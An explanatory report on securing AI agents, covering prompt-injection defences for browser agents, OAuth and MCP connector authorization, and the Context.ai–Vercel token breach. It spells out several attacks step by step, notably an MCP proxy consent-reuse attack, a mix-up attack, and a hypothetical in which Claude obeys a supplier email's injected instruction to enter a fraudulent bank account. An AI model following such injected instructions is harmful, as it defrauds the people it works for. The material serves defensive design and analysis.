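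UCM failed only on the remaining six attacks, in which the attacker supplied false data instead of an instruction. These attacks succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. Six scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but they confirm the weakness that Nikolić and colleagues described.

The SOPGuard and SPIDES papers each reported zero successful attacks on its own benchmark. The UCM and CELLMATE papers also reported zero, using attacks based on WASP, an existing benchmark of prompt injection against web agents. For SPIDES, the zero follows from its rules as long as the labels are correct, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rules.

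The researchers also assumed an ideal user who approves every safe request and refuses every unsafe one. Real users get tired of prompts and approve them too readily, so the number of requests matters. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When the researchers added approvals to the other defences until those defences gave the same protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM at every limit up to eight approvals per task.

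### Should agents follow the same-origin policy?

Trail of Bits recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to AI agents, since it has protected the web well for decades. SOPGuard is the most complete attempt to do so. *SPIDES* argues that extending the policy would be insufficient because data can leak within one origin, and unnecessary because many legitimate tasks move data between origins.

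The paper supports each claim with a case from MicroNet. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a deals website against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs and SPIDES in four. The other case was the direct message requesting the user's private recovery email. SOPGuard did not prompt for approval, and the address ended up in the user's public profile on the same social network in all 25 runs.

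SPIDES blocked all 25, but its rules would still have let an agent type the address into the profile after reading the message. The rules require approval only for the click that saves the change. This works on a page with a save button but would be less reliable in an application that saves text as the user types, since SPIDES treats filling in a form as having no important effect until someone submits it.

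SOPGuard lets the user approve a transfer between sites, so it does not ban the transfers that *SPIDES* considers necessary. The two differ mainly on when to ask the user. SOPGuard asks whenever data is about to cross between origins, while *SPIDES* asks when untrusted text may have influenced an action with consequences, or may be sending data to a site that should not have it.

Applied to the invoice assistant, the published rules would produce quite different results. The table assumes that SPIDES has correct labels for every site.

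| What the agent is about to do | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Type the invoice number from the email into the portal's search box | Asks | Asks, unless the email's label permits the portal to read it |
| Mark the invoice as received after comparing the amounts | Does not ask | Asks, because the supplier's text has influenced the click |
| Change bank details in the portal because a comment there says to | Does not ask | Hides the comment, or asks if the agent has read it |
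| Open payroll because the email says to | Does not ask | Hides the instruction, or asks if the agent has read it |
| Type a payroll figure into the portal by mistake, having read nothing untrusted | Asks | Does not ask |

For this task, restoring the same-origin policy would flag a routine search but miss the most direct way to commit fraud, which is changing the bank details inside the portal. SPIDES does better against the attacks, but it would probably ask for approval too often. The agent has to know whether the supplier's amount matches the order before it can decide what to do. Once it reads the answer, SPIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and requires approval for every later click in the portal. Giving those approvals might take the employee longer than processing the invoice by hand.

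Both designs check what the agent does in the browser, but the assistant creates the ledger entry through a connector, so neither would examine the amount and account number it sends. Google's design does extend to tools outside the browser, by sorting their calls into reading and writing and checking that each suits the task. The SPIDES work also covered only agents that read a page's text, so the assistant would need some other way to read the scanned invoice, which is an image.

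### Who would label the pages?

Chrome's origin sets and SOPGuard require nothing from websites because every page already has an origin. The other designs depend on someone describing each site in detail.

For UCM, Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 patterns per site to pick out the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. A site usually displays all its reviews or comments the same way, so one pattern can cover thousands of them. SPIDES also needs information about who may read each confidential item, which requires knowledge of the business as well as the page. CELLMATE needs a description of every action that matters for security. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and developers would have to update it whenever those functions changed.

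Nikolić and colleagues also tried to automate UCM's labels. They removed all the text from each page so an attacker's words could not influence the result, then had a model identify the untrusted parts from the page's structure alone. It found all of them on Reddit but missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. The automatic labels would be useful as a first draft, but they cannot support the guarantee that makes UCM attractive, because a single missed comment section would be enough for an injection.

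Even correct labels help only if the agent's software applies them. In a discussion at W3C (2025), the web standards body, one participant suggested that an agent helping a disabled user might need to ignore a "sensitive data" label to do its job. SPIDES partly avoids this conflict because it can show the user text that it hides from the model. Site operators would still have little reason to write labels until browser makers agreed to support them.

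Supporters compare labeling a site to adding accessibility information or security headers, which many sites already do. Nikolić and colleagues note that 3,000 domains account for half of internet traffic, so labels on a fairly small number of sites could protect a lot of browsing. Labels would help the invoice assistant less, because companies use browser agents partly to reach supplier portals and old internal systems that have no connector, and the operators of those sites are probably among the least likely to add labels.

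SPIDES handles an unlabelled portal badly. If the employee adds it to the list of trusted sites, SPIDES treats every unlabelled part as trusted and public, including comments from strangers. If the employee leaves it off the list, SPIDES treats the company's order data on the portal as public and assumes the employee has no account there.

A company could write the missing descriptions itself. Nikolić and colleagues added their labels to GitLab through a proxy, a program between the browser and the site, without changing GitLab's code. Meng and colleagues expect administrators to write some of CELLMATE's policies. This seems practical for the company's own payroll and webmail systems. Descriptions of the supplier's portal would be harder to maintain, because the supplier can redesign its pages without telling its customers. If a label no longer matched anything on the page, the agent would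 be able to see the text that the label used to cover.

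## How an API connector acquires and keeps access

A connector avoids most of the problems that web pages cause. In the invoice example, the ledger connector sends the ledger a structured request to create a draft entry, so nobody has to label the parts of a page or work out which frame received a click. But the connector's credential, unlike the browser's cookies, is often stored on a server owned by the AI vendor or another company, where it can keep working when the employee is away or has stopped using the agent.

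Many connectors get this credential as a token through OAuth. Unlike a password, which would let the connector do everything the account can do, a token covers only a stated range of data and actions, called its scope. The employee can also cancel the token without changing the password.

### One grant, step by step

Suppose the accounts department stops the agent from reading webmail in the browser and gives it a mail connector. In *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues summarise the three roles in OAuth. The client manages tokens, the authorization server issues them, and the resource server accepts them. Here the connector is the client, and the mail provider runs both servers. The grant then goes through seven stages:

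1. **Request.** The employee clicks "Connect mail". The connector sends the browser to the mail provider's authorization page, along with the connector's client ID, the scopes it wants, an address to return to and a random value called "state".
2. **Consent.** The employee signs in, and the provider shows the connector's name and the requested scopes. If the employee approves, the provider sends the browser back to the connector with a temporary code.
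3. **Access token.** The connector checks that the state value belongs to this employee's session. Its server then sends the code straight to the provider's server and receives an access token, which never passes through the browser.
4. **Refresh token.** The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the connector stores.
5. **Call.** When the agent asks for messages from the paper supplier, the connector attaches the access token to the request. The provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
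6. **Expiry.** The access token stops working after a set time, often about an hour. The connector exchanges the refresh token for a new one without involving the employee.
7. **Revocation.** The employee or an administrator cancels the grant at the provider, and the refresh token stops working. An access token that the provider has already issued may last until it expires, if the application checks only the token's signature and date.

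The employee takes part in the first two stages and perhaps the last. Access tokens expire after an hour, which limits what a thief can do with one, but the connector keeps its access for as long as the refresh token works, which may be months. A refresh token is normally useless without the connector's own client credentials, though an intruder on the connector's servers might well find both. Uninstalling the AI application doesn't necessarily revoke anything, because the mail provider stores the record of the grant.

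MCP uses OAuth for servers that an AI application reaches over the web, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges text directly with the AI application should take its credentials from the environment, the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. Such a server might hold a ledger key that somebody pasted into a configuration file. The employee would see no consent screen, and the key might have no expiry date.

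An MCP client has to place some trust in the MCP server even to find the right authorization server, because it fetches addresses that the MCP server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply an address inside the client's own network, such as the one where a cloud machine gets its credentials. The client can reach that address on behalf of an attacker who can't, which makes it a confused deputy before anyone has granted it a token. The recommended defences include refusing private network addresses and checking each redirect as carefully as the original address.

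### Whose rights limit the agent

A connector may act on behalf of an employee or through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. When it acts for an employee, the ledger should allow a request only if the grant's scopes cover it and the employee is allowed to make it. When it uses a service account, the agent is limited to the rights the company gave that account, regardless of who is using the agent.

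Suppose a clerk may create draft entries and a manager may approve payments. If the clerk grants the agent a scope that covers both, the ledger will still refuse an approval, because the clerk has no right to approve payments. But if the whole department shares one service account, that account can approve payments because the manager needs to. The ledger will then accept an approval that the clerk requests, or one that a supplier's email induces the agent to make while working for the clerk. The connector would have to check the clerk's rights itself, since every request reaches the ledger under the service account. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem, because it held its own licence while acting on its users' instructions.

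| | On behalf of an employee | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on direct actions | The employee's rights, within the scopes | The account's own rights |
| A clerk asks for something only a manager may do | The ledger refuses | The ledger accepts if the account has the right, unless the connector checks first |
| The employee changes jobs | The limit moves with the employee's rights | No change |
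| The employee leaves | Access should end when the company disables the employee's account | Access continues |

Neither delegated access nor a service account is always safer. A finance director who connects an agent gives it a very high access limit, whereas a service account that can only create drafts has fewer rights than almost anyone in the department. The limit on delegated access can also rise without anyone noticing. If a clerk who connected an agent in January becomes a manager in March, the January grant may start to cover approvals without a new consent screen.

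Some providers also let an administrator authorise a service account to act as any employee in the company. Each call is then limited to one employee's rights, but the program chooses which employee, so it can access everyone's data within the scopes.

### Scopes wider than the task

The invoice assistant needs this morning's messages from one supplier. A mail provider may define its scopes by type of action, such as reading or sending, and not by sender. The connector then has to request permission to read the whole mailbox. If the supplier sent 60 of the 40,000 messages there, the grant covers more than 600 times as many messages as the job requires. It also lasts much longer than the few minutes the job takes.

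A program that can only read mail may still be able to access other accounts, because mailboxes contain password-reset links and sign-in codes.

Scopes are broad partly because a provider has to define them before it knows what anyone will build. A mail provider, for example, doesn't know which senders are suppliers. A consent screen with a hundred narrow choices would also be hard to read. Developers have reason to request everything at the start, since each later request interrupts the user. The result is the kind of fixed list of rights that Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro criticised.

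A connector's developer can narrow the access in code. For example, the connector could let the model choose a supplier from a list and return only messages from that supplier's address. Injected text then couldn't lead the agent to a message about payroll. But the token still gives access to the whole mailbox, so anyone who stole it could bypass the connector's code. If the company has its suppliers write to a separate invoice mailbox and connects only that one, the same scope exposes only the mail in that mailbox, both to the agent and to anyone who steals the token.

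### One client identity for many clients

An MCP server often connects AI applications to another company's service. The applications are its clients, and it is itself a client of the service. Model Context Protocol calls such a server a proxy and explains how an attacker can turn one into a confused deputy without any language model making a mistake.

Suppose a small firm runs an MCP proxy for the ledger. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the ledger's authorization server, regardless of which AI application is connecting. AI applications can register with the proxy automatically, and each supplies the address where the proxy should send users back. When the employee first connects the invoice assistant, the ledger shows a consent screen for the proxy. After the employee approves, the ledger sets a cookie in the browser so that it can skip the consent screen next time.

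An attacker can exploit that earlier consent as follows:

1. The attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own site.
2. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization for this program.
3. The employee clicks, and the browser arrives at the ledger with the consent cookie. The ledger recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen.
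4. The ledger sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a ledger token. The proxy then creates a code of its own and sends the browser to the attacker's address with it.
5. The attacker exchanges the second code for a token to the proxy and can now use the ledger as the employee.

The ledger had the employee's consent for the proxy, and the proxy returned the browser to a registered address. But the employee had meant to approve the proxy only for the invoice assistant. The ledger can't distinguish requests made for the assistant from requests made for the attacker's program, because both carry the same client ID.

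The attack requires all four of these conditions: a fixed client ID, automatic registration, a remembered consent, and a proxy that doesn't obtain consent for each client separately. The proxy's operator can remove the last one. Before forwarding anyone to the ledger, the proxy must show its own page naming the AI application, the scopes and the return address, and remember the approval only for that user and that application. It must also compare return addresses exactly, without wildcards, and prevent clickjacking by stopping other sites from displaying the page in a frame.

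When the browser returns, the proxy checks the state value against a cookie to confirm that the same browser began the process. If the proxy sets that cookie before the employee approves, an attacker can construct a link that skips the approval page, and the check will still succeed.

A consent page for each application should stop the silent version of the attack, but the employee still has to notice that something is wrong. A program that registers itself may be able to choose its own name, and an attacker would probably pick one like "Invoice Assistant". The return address is harder to disguise, though few people in an accounts department would think to check it.

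### Why a token should name its recipient

In the proxy attack, AI applications use one token to reach the proxy, and the proxy uses another to reach the ledger. A developer might find it simpler to take whatever token the AI application sends and forward it to the ledger unchanged. MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

OAuth tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Suppose a company's authorization server issues tokens for two MCP servers, one for the ledger and one for a meeting-room calendar. The assistant has to send the calendar server a token with every request. If that token doesn't specify which server it is for, whoever controls the calendar server can present it to the ledger server, which will accept it as a valid token for a real employee. An attacker who breaks into a minor service like the calendar could therefore gain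 access to the ledger.

To prevent this, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to name the intended server in a "resource" field when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token. The authorization server can then record that recipient, or "audience", in the token. Each MCP server must reject tokens meant for another server, so the ledger server would refuse the calendar token. This works only if the company's authorization server supports binding tokens to an audience.

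Passthrough can also let an AI application bypass a connector's limits. If only the ledger connector's code enforces the draft-only rule, an AI application whose token works directly at the ledger could skip the connector and post a final entry. The connector should accept only tokens issued for it and call the ledger with a separate token that the AI application never sees. Separate tokens also make it easier to establish later which client made a request, since with passthrough the ledger's logs may attribute the call to the wrong source.

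Naming the intended recipient in a token limits which service accepts it, but not who can present it. A thief who steals a mail token can still use it with the mail provider, so the security of whoever stores the tokens matters at least as much as their format.

### When another company stores the tokens

An agent that works with twenty applications for a thousand employees may need 20,000 tokens, and many developers would rather not manage them themselves. Agent platforms offer a token manager, a service that runs the OAuth process and stores the resulting tokens. Luo and colleagues call this "OAuth-as-a-Service" and count Microsoft's Copilot Studio among the platforms that use it.

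The agent then deals in connections. A connection is a record of a token that a particular tool issued to a particular agent for a particular user, where a "tool" means an application such as a mailbox or a ledger. Setting one up adds a stage before and after the usual grant:

- The agent sends the token manager the tool's ID, the user's ID and a secret key that identifies the agent's developer. The token manager creates an empty connection and returns its ID, with a link for the user to follow.
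- The user follows the link and consents. The token manager receives the token and stores it in the connection.
- When the agent wants to read a file, it sends the connection ID and its secret key. Depending on the platform, the token manager either hands over the token or makes the call itself and returns the result.

On platforms of the second kind, the agent's developer never holds a token, so an intruder on the developer's servers will not find any there, though the secret key would still be worth stealing. But two companies now share the client's role. The OAuth standards were written for a single client, so platforms have had to invent their own ways of coordinating the two companies.

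An ordinary client creates the state value, ties it to the user's session and checks it when the browser returns. After the split, the agent has the session with the user, but the token manager creates the state value and receives the code. The token manager can match the code to a connection, but it needs the agent's help to confirm that the person who consented is the person for whom the agent opened that connection.

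An attacker who uses the same invoice assistant could therefore start a mail connection under their own name and send the consent link to the employee. If the employee consents, or if the provider skips the prompt because of an earlier consent, the employee's mail token is stored in the attacker's connection. The attacker can then read the employee's mail by asking the assistant for their own.

Luo and colleagues call this cross-user confusion, and describe similar attacks in which a malicious agent targets an honest agent on the same platform, or a malicious tool targets an honest tool. Each of the three attacks corresponds to one part of the connection record, so a token manager that checks only two parts remains open to the attack on the third. In the worst case, the attacker takes over the user's account at the tool without the user's explicit consent. The group found vulnerable products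 from several vendors, and a year earlier had found related account-linking flaws in 24 major platforms, including smart-home systems, voice assistants and workflow tools. This suggests that developers commonly get account linking wrong in OAuth even without the split.

Connection IDs are not secret, which is safe only if the token manager never accepts one as proof of identity. Model Context Protocol has a similar rule for the handles that servers use to keep track of a shopping cart or a workflow. A server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and it should take the user's identity from a verified token, not from anything the client supplies.

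### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In April 2026, access that one employee had granted to an AI product led to the exposure of customer data at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel and the AI product's maker both published accounts, which agree on the main sequence of events.

Context.ai, a startup, released its AI Office Suite for individual users in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications through another company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have let the employee give the product this broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides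 the company's mail and documents.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the AWS environment and its consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. One of those tokens appears to have been used to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

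According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' "non-sensitive" environment variables, which are settings that a hosted application reads when it runs. The label is misleading because it means only that Vercel can turn the stored setting back into readable text. Customers may have kept passwords, database credentials or signing keys in settings they had not marked as sensitive, and Vercel told them to treat such values as exposed and replace them.

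Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Such tampering would have spread the damage much further. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The scopes on the employee's consent screen would have described access to Google services. But the grant could also be used to reach, through the employee's Vercel account, the secrets of companies that had never given Context.ai access. To foresee this, someone reading the consent screen would also have had to know what the employee's Google account could open at Vercel and what customers stored there.

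Neither company explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the Workspace account, or from there into Vercel. An OAuth token does not reveal a password. With access to the employee's mail, the attacker might have used sign-in links or password resets, but that is a guess. An office suite has no obvious need for a user's whole mailbox, and if the guess is right, a grant limited to documents would probably have stopped the attack early.

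Neither account mentions prompt injection, and the attacker did not need it, because the token itself was available. Better resistance to hostile text would therefore not have helped. Naming the recipient in the token would not have helped either, since the attacker used a Google token at Google. Multi-factor authentication generally has no effect on this step because it protects sign-in, and the employee had already signed in when making the grant.

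Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai's small outside tool, while Context.ai points to the "Allow All" grant and the Vercel settings that permitted it. Both are probably right, because the attack on Vercel required both the theft and the broad grant. An administrator could have blocked the grant by requiring approval for new applications. Shutting down the servers that hold tokens doesn't cancel copies already taken. Context.ai could perhaps have ended the danger in March by treating every stored token as stolen, although the attacker may have used the Vercel token by then.

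Secondary accounts give different dates for the start of the intrusion. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) dates the breach of Context.ai's OAuth application to 2024. One version of an analysis by the security company Trend Micro puts the start of the intrusion around June 2024, and another puts it in about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer malware infected a system at Context.ai. The later date is much more plausible. Context.ai released the product in June 2025, so no employee could have granted it access a year earlier, and a February infection is consistent with the company discovering the intrusion in March.

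IT Brew attributes the attack to ShinyHunters, which it also blames for the 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift. In that breach too, the attackers took tokens from one supplier and used them to reach data at another, Salesforce. Ted Shorter of Keyfactor, which sells software for managing digital identities, told IT Brew that the long-term keys connecting such services are in effect "fixed passwords".

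In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to reach some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT data through flaws in other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* does not name that software or mention OAuth grants, so it is unclear whether the intrusion involved delegated access.

Issuing tokens only when a program needs them makes stored tokens less useful to a thief. Vercel Connect, which became generally available in August 2026, gives applications and agents short-lived, scoped tokens for more than 100 other services (Vercel, 2026). An application proves its identity to Vercel each time, so it does not have to keep a long-lived secret. A thief who copied a token would have less time to use it, but an intruder who controlled the running application could presumably keep requesting new ones. Short lifetimes also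 don't narrow a token's scope. If the mail provider's narrowest scope is the whole mailbox, even a token that lasts five minutes covers all 40,000 messages.

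## Central approval of connectors and what it leaves open

With an ordinary OAuth grant, the employee decides whether to connect an application. If employees connect twenty applications, twenty providers hold the records, and an administrator may have to check with all of them to learn which AI applications can reach the company's data. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, call this "OAuth Sprawl". When an employee leaves, the administrator has to revoke access at every service, and any connection the administrator misses may keep working.

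Restricting who may consent can make security worse. Supabase, a database host, used to let only an organisation's owners connect Claude. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes Supabase's security chief as saying that the alternative was to give the whole team personal access tokens.

### From sign-in to tool call

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that signs staff in and records their groups and roles. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable. The extension relies on an identity assertion, a short-lived signed statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025), a draft internet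 standard, defines the format.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the sequence. For a clerk who uses the invoice assistant, it would run like this:

1. **Sign-in.** The clerk signs in to the AI application through the identity provider, and the application keeps the proof of sign-in.
2. **Assertion.** The application sends that proof to the identity provider and requests an assertion for the ledger. The identity provider checks the company's policy and, if the policy allows the connection, signs the assertion.
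3. **Exchange.** The application sends the assertion to the ledger's authorization server, which validates it and returns an access token.
4. **Call.** The application attaches the token to each request it sends to the ledger connector.

The clerk takes part only in the first step. No consent screen appears.

The ledger's authorization server has to check the assertion, and Anthropic gives developers nine checks for this. They include that the assertion comes from the issuer this customer registered, that it names this authorization server as its recipient, that it names the client presenting it, and that nobody has used it before.

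Anthropic also tells developers not to issue a refresh token in this exchange. Claude therefore has to get a new assertion when an access token expires, which lets the identity provider apply the company's current policy. Renewing an ordinary grant with a refresh token skips this check.

Central approval makes revocation much simpler but not instant. Revocation takes effect immediately only for new tokens, although Model Context Protocol describes it as immediate. Notion, whose workspace software supports the extension, says an active connection can continue for up to eight hours after an administrator removes someone in the identity provider. To end it sooner, the administrator must also disconnect that person in Notion.

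### Who decides what

Central approval still leaves several decisions with other parties.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| May this clerk connect this AI application to the ledger? | The identity provider, from the clerk's groups and roles and any conditions on access |
| Which connectors and scopes may the AI application request for each role? | An administrator, in the AI application's settings |
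| What token does the application receive, and for how long? | The ledger's authorization server |
| May the clerk see or change this record? | The ledger, on each request |
| Which operation should the agent call, and with what values? | The model |

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, stresses the third row. After the identity provider approves a connection, Atlassian applies its own policy, may narrow the scopes and issues its own token. Notion stresses the fourth row, since Claude gets the same access to Notion that the member already has.

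Administrators can restrict a connector by group or role in two places. The identity provider might allow the ledger connection only for the accounts group. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains that Claude's settings can then limit the scopes for a particular role. For example, clerks could connect with permission to create drafts and managers with permission to approve them.

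Anthropic also offers a beta version in which Claude signs the assertion itself. A company can use this without a separate identity provider, but the assertion shows only that the user is a current member of the company's Claude organisation. It contains no groups, so any distinction between clerks and managers has to come from Claude's settings or the ledger's own records. The ledger also has to trust the agent's vendor to identify the user. The issuer addresses for different Claude customers differ only in their last part, so a ledger that compared only the host name would admit other companies' users. ShadowPrompt exploited a similarly loose match in Claude's browser extension.

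### Support so far

Anthropic made the feature generally available in Claude on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026). WorkOS, which sells authentication software, lists connectors from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. Exa, a search company, has since added its own. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has had the feature in preview since June.

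Okta is the only outside identity provider that works with the extension in Claude, according to Slack. Atlassian's customers have asked for Microsoft Entra ID, which Atlassian had not formally tested when it logged the request. Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication* lists two options, Okta and Claude's own assertions. The identity provider, the AI application and the connector must all support the extension, so most companies will probably run it alongside individual consents for some time.

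### The July 2026 specification and the mix-up attack

Connectors that employees approve themselves use MCP's ordinary authorization, which a new version of the specification tightened on 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements and notes that all were already familiar in OAuth. The most important protects against a mix-up attack, in which a client sends one service's authorization code to another.

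Suppose the clerk connects the assistant to a meeting-room calendar, and an attacker controls the calendar's authorization server. The attack could go as follows:

1. The assistant's software records that it is connecting to the calendar and sends the browser to the calendar's authorization server.
2. That server redirects the browser to the ledger's authorization server, using the assistant's client ID.
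3. The clerk approves without noticing the ledger's name, or the ledger skips the question because of an earlier consent. The ledger then sends a code back to the assistant.
4. The assistant's software is still completing a calendar connection, so it sends the ledger's code to the calendar's server.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a ledger token, provided the ledger does not also require a client secret.

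MCP clients already use a scheme called PKCE, in which they send a one-time secret with the code so that a thief who has only the code cannot use it. PKCE does not help here because the client sends the secret to the attacker too. Naming the token's intended recipient doesn't help either, as Model Context Protocol points out, because the attacker handles the request before the ledger does.

Under the July rules, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. An authorization server should include its own address in the "iss" field of its response, and the client must check that this address exactly matches the issuer it recorded. The ledger's address would not match the calendar's, so the client would discard the code.

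Clients must check the field when it is present, but the specification only recommends that servers send it. If the ledger omits the field and the attacker's server has not advertised that it sends one, the client proceeds and the attack can still work. McCaffrey (2026) therefore slightly overstates the protection in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* by writing that it "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks". According to Model Context Protocol, a later version is expected to make the field compulsory. Enterprise-managed connections largely avoid the problem, because the ledger never sends a code through the browser and the assertion names the server that may accept it.

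Another July change clarifies that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them, so the client must not use them with any other. The rest cover how clients find the right authorization server, how they describe themselves when registering, and how they obtain refresh tokens or further scopes. When a token's scope is too narrow for a call, the server can list the scopes required and the client can request a new token. The server may choose those scopes according to the call's arguments, so a ledger could require an extra scope for drafts above €5,000. The client should also request every scope it had before, so a grant that starts small can grow during a long job, and this procedure does not shrink it again.

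Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*. WorkOS says developers still often leave out both this step and the server's check that the token was issued for it.

### An injected instruction with a valid token

InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* explains that the identity provider's policy determines who may connect which client to a server, and with what scope. Subsequent calls do not pass through the identity provider, so it cannot evaluate individual actions.

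Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction for Claude to enter a €4,800 invoice payable to a new bank account. The company has approved Claude for the ledger, the clerk belongs to the accounts group, and the scope covers creating drafts. Claude follows the instruction and calls the connector's "create draft" operation with the attacker's account number.

The clerk's token is genuine and unexpired, names the ledger as the recipient, and covers the operation. The clerk is also allowed to create drafts, so every check passes. The identity provider takes no part in the call. If the token has expired, Claude gets a new assertion and retries without showing the clerk anything. The identity provider can refuse at that point, but it has no information about the account number, so it can only decide again whether the clerk may connect.

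Central approval reduces the agent's authority. If the email pointed Claude to a payroll connector that the clerk's group may not use, Claude could not get a token for it. The remaining risk is in how Claude uses the connectors the job requires.

### Limits on tools and arguments

Vendors have added controls that apply after a connection exists. The simplest disables individual tools, which are the operations a connector offers to the model. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) describes how administrators can switch tools on or off for a whole organisation or one workspace. They can block all tools that write data, or a single operation such as deleting a file.

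In Claude, an administrator can set a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Enterprise customers have been able to choose tools for each custom role since May, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Some connectors require further steps. Before employees can use the write tools for Microsoft 365, a Microsoft Entra administrator must consent to the wider permissions and a Claude administrator must turn the tools on.

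ChatGPT also separates read actions from write actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that lets an administrator allow actions a developer adds later, disable them, or allow only those that read data. A connector can therefore change after an administrator approves it. If the ledger's developer adds an "approve payment" operation in an update and the administrator has enabled all new actions, the agent gets access to that operation without a further decision by the administrator. Some apps do not support these controls, and in OpenAI's Workspace Agents, each agent's builder chooses the settings.

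These switches usually don't change the token. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app permission does not revoke access already granted at the provider. If the token's scope covers deletion, someone who stole the token could still delete records after the administrator had blocked the delete tool. A narrower scope would protect against both the agent and the thief, so administrators should use one where the provider offers it.

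Blocking write tools also cannot solve the invoice problem, because the job requires creating a draft, which is a write. If approval is required, the clerk can catch the false account number, but only by comparing it with the supplier's record. Read tools can also do harm, because each search sends its arguments to the connector's operator, and an injection could put private data in those arguments.

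Software can check those arguments before a call runs. Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview* describes a beta feature that sends every prompt, as well as tool calls through connectors, to a server the customer runs, which allows or denies each one before Claude continues. A company could use this server to look for payroll data or unfamiliar account numbers. *Inference hooks* says customers can choose a timeout and what happens if the check fails. If a company chooses to let calls through, they will go unchecked while its server is down.

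For the ledger, the check would be more dependable in the connector itself, because it would then cover every AI application that uses the connector. The connector could reject any draft whose account number differs from the one on file, and compare the amount with the purchase order. The table shows how the three kinds of control would handle some injected requests, assuming the clerk's scope covers all of the ledger's operations.

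| Injected request | Identity provider's policy | Tools limited to lookup and drafts | Argument check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payslip through a payroll connector the clerk may not use | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Delete a supplier from the ledger | Allows it | Stops it | Not needed |
| Create a draft with the attacker's account number | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it if the connector compares the number with the supplier's record |
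| Create a draft with an inflated amount for the right supplier | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it only if the connector has a reliable order to compare |

The last case is the hardest because some invoices have no purchase order. A fixed ceiling would stop an absurdly large amount but not a modest overcharge, so someone would still have to review those drafts.

### Losing the consent screen

Central approval makes connectors easier to administer. Anthropic quotes an engineer at Ramp, a finance software company, as saying that the company connected 2,000 employees through Okta with no extra steps for them. One policy is much easier to review than 2,000 people's separate choices, and the identity provider blocks new connections for anyone who has left the company.

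Central approval covers only the connectors a company manages. Anthropic still lets employees add personal connectors, and Notion says that individual connections from other AI tools keep working. Central approval of Claude's connectors would not have prevented the "Allow All" grant at Vercel, because the employee had signed up for an outside product.

Central approval may also stop an existing rule from applying. In Atlassian, identity-provider policy replaces the domain list that normally controls which MCP clients may connect, whereas Notion still enforces its own list of allowed AI applications. An administrator who assumes that Atlassian works like Notion could allow a client that the domain list had blocked.

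If an administrator leaves individual sign-in on, Claude falls back to it when the managed connection fails. This prevents an outage from locking people out, but it also brings back the individual grants that the company was trying to replace. Anthropic lets administrators require the identity provider for a given connector, which also stops employees from accidentally linking a personal account to a work tool.

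The consent screen that central approval removes had some value because it named the application and the scopes, and it might alert an employee who had not meant to connect anything. Atlassian presents its absence as an advantage, writing that "users barely notice it". Posta, Pathan and Kobler go further in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, calling per-user consent the wrong model for a company. They are probably right that an accounts clerk is poorly equipped to judge OAuth scopes, and the "Allow All" grant suggests that a consent screen is weak protection against careless approval.

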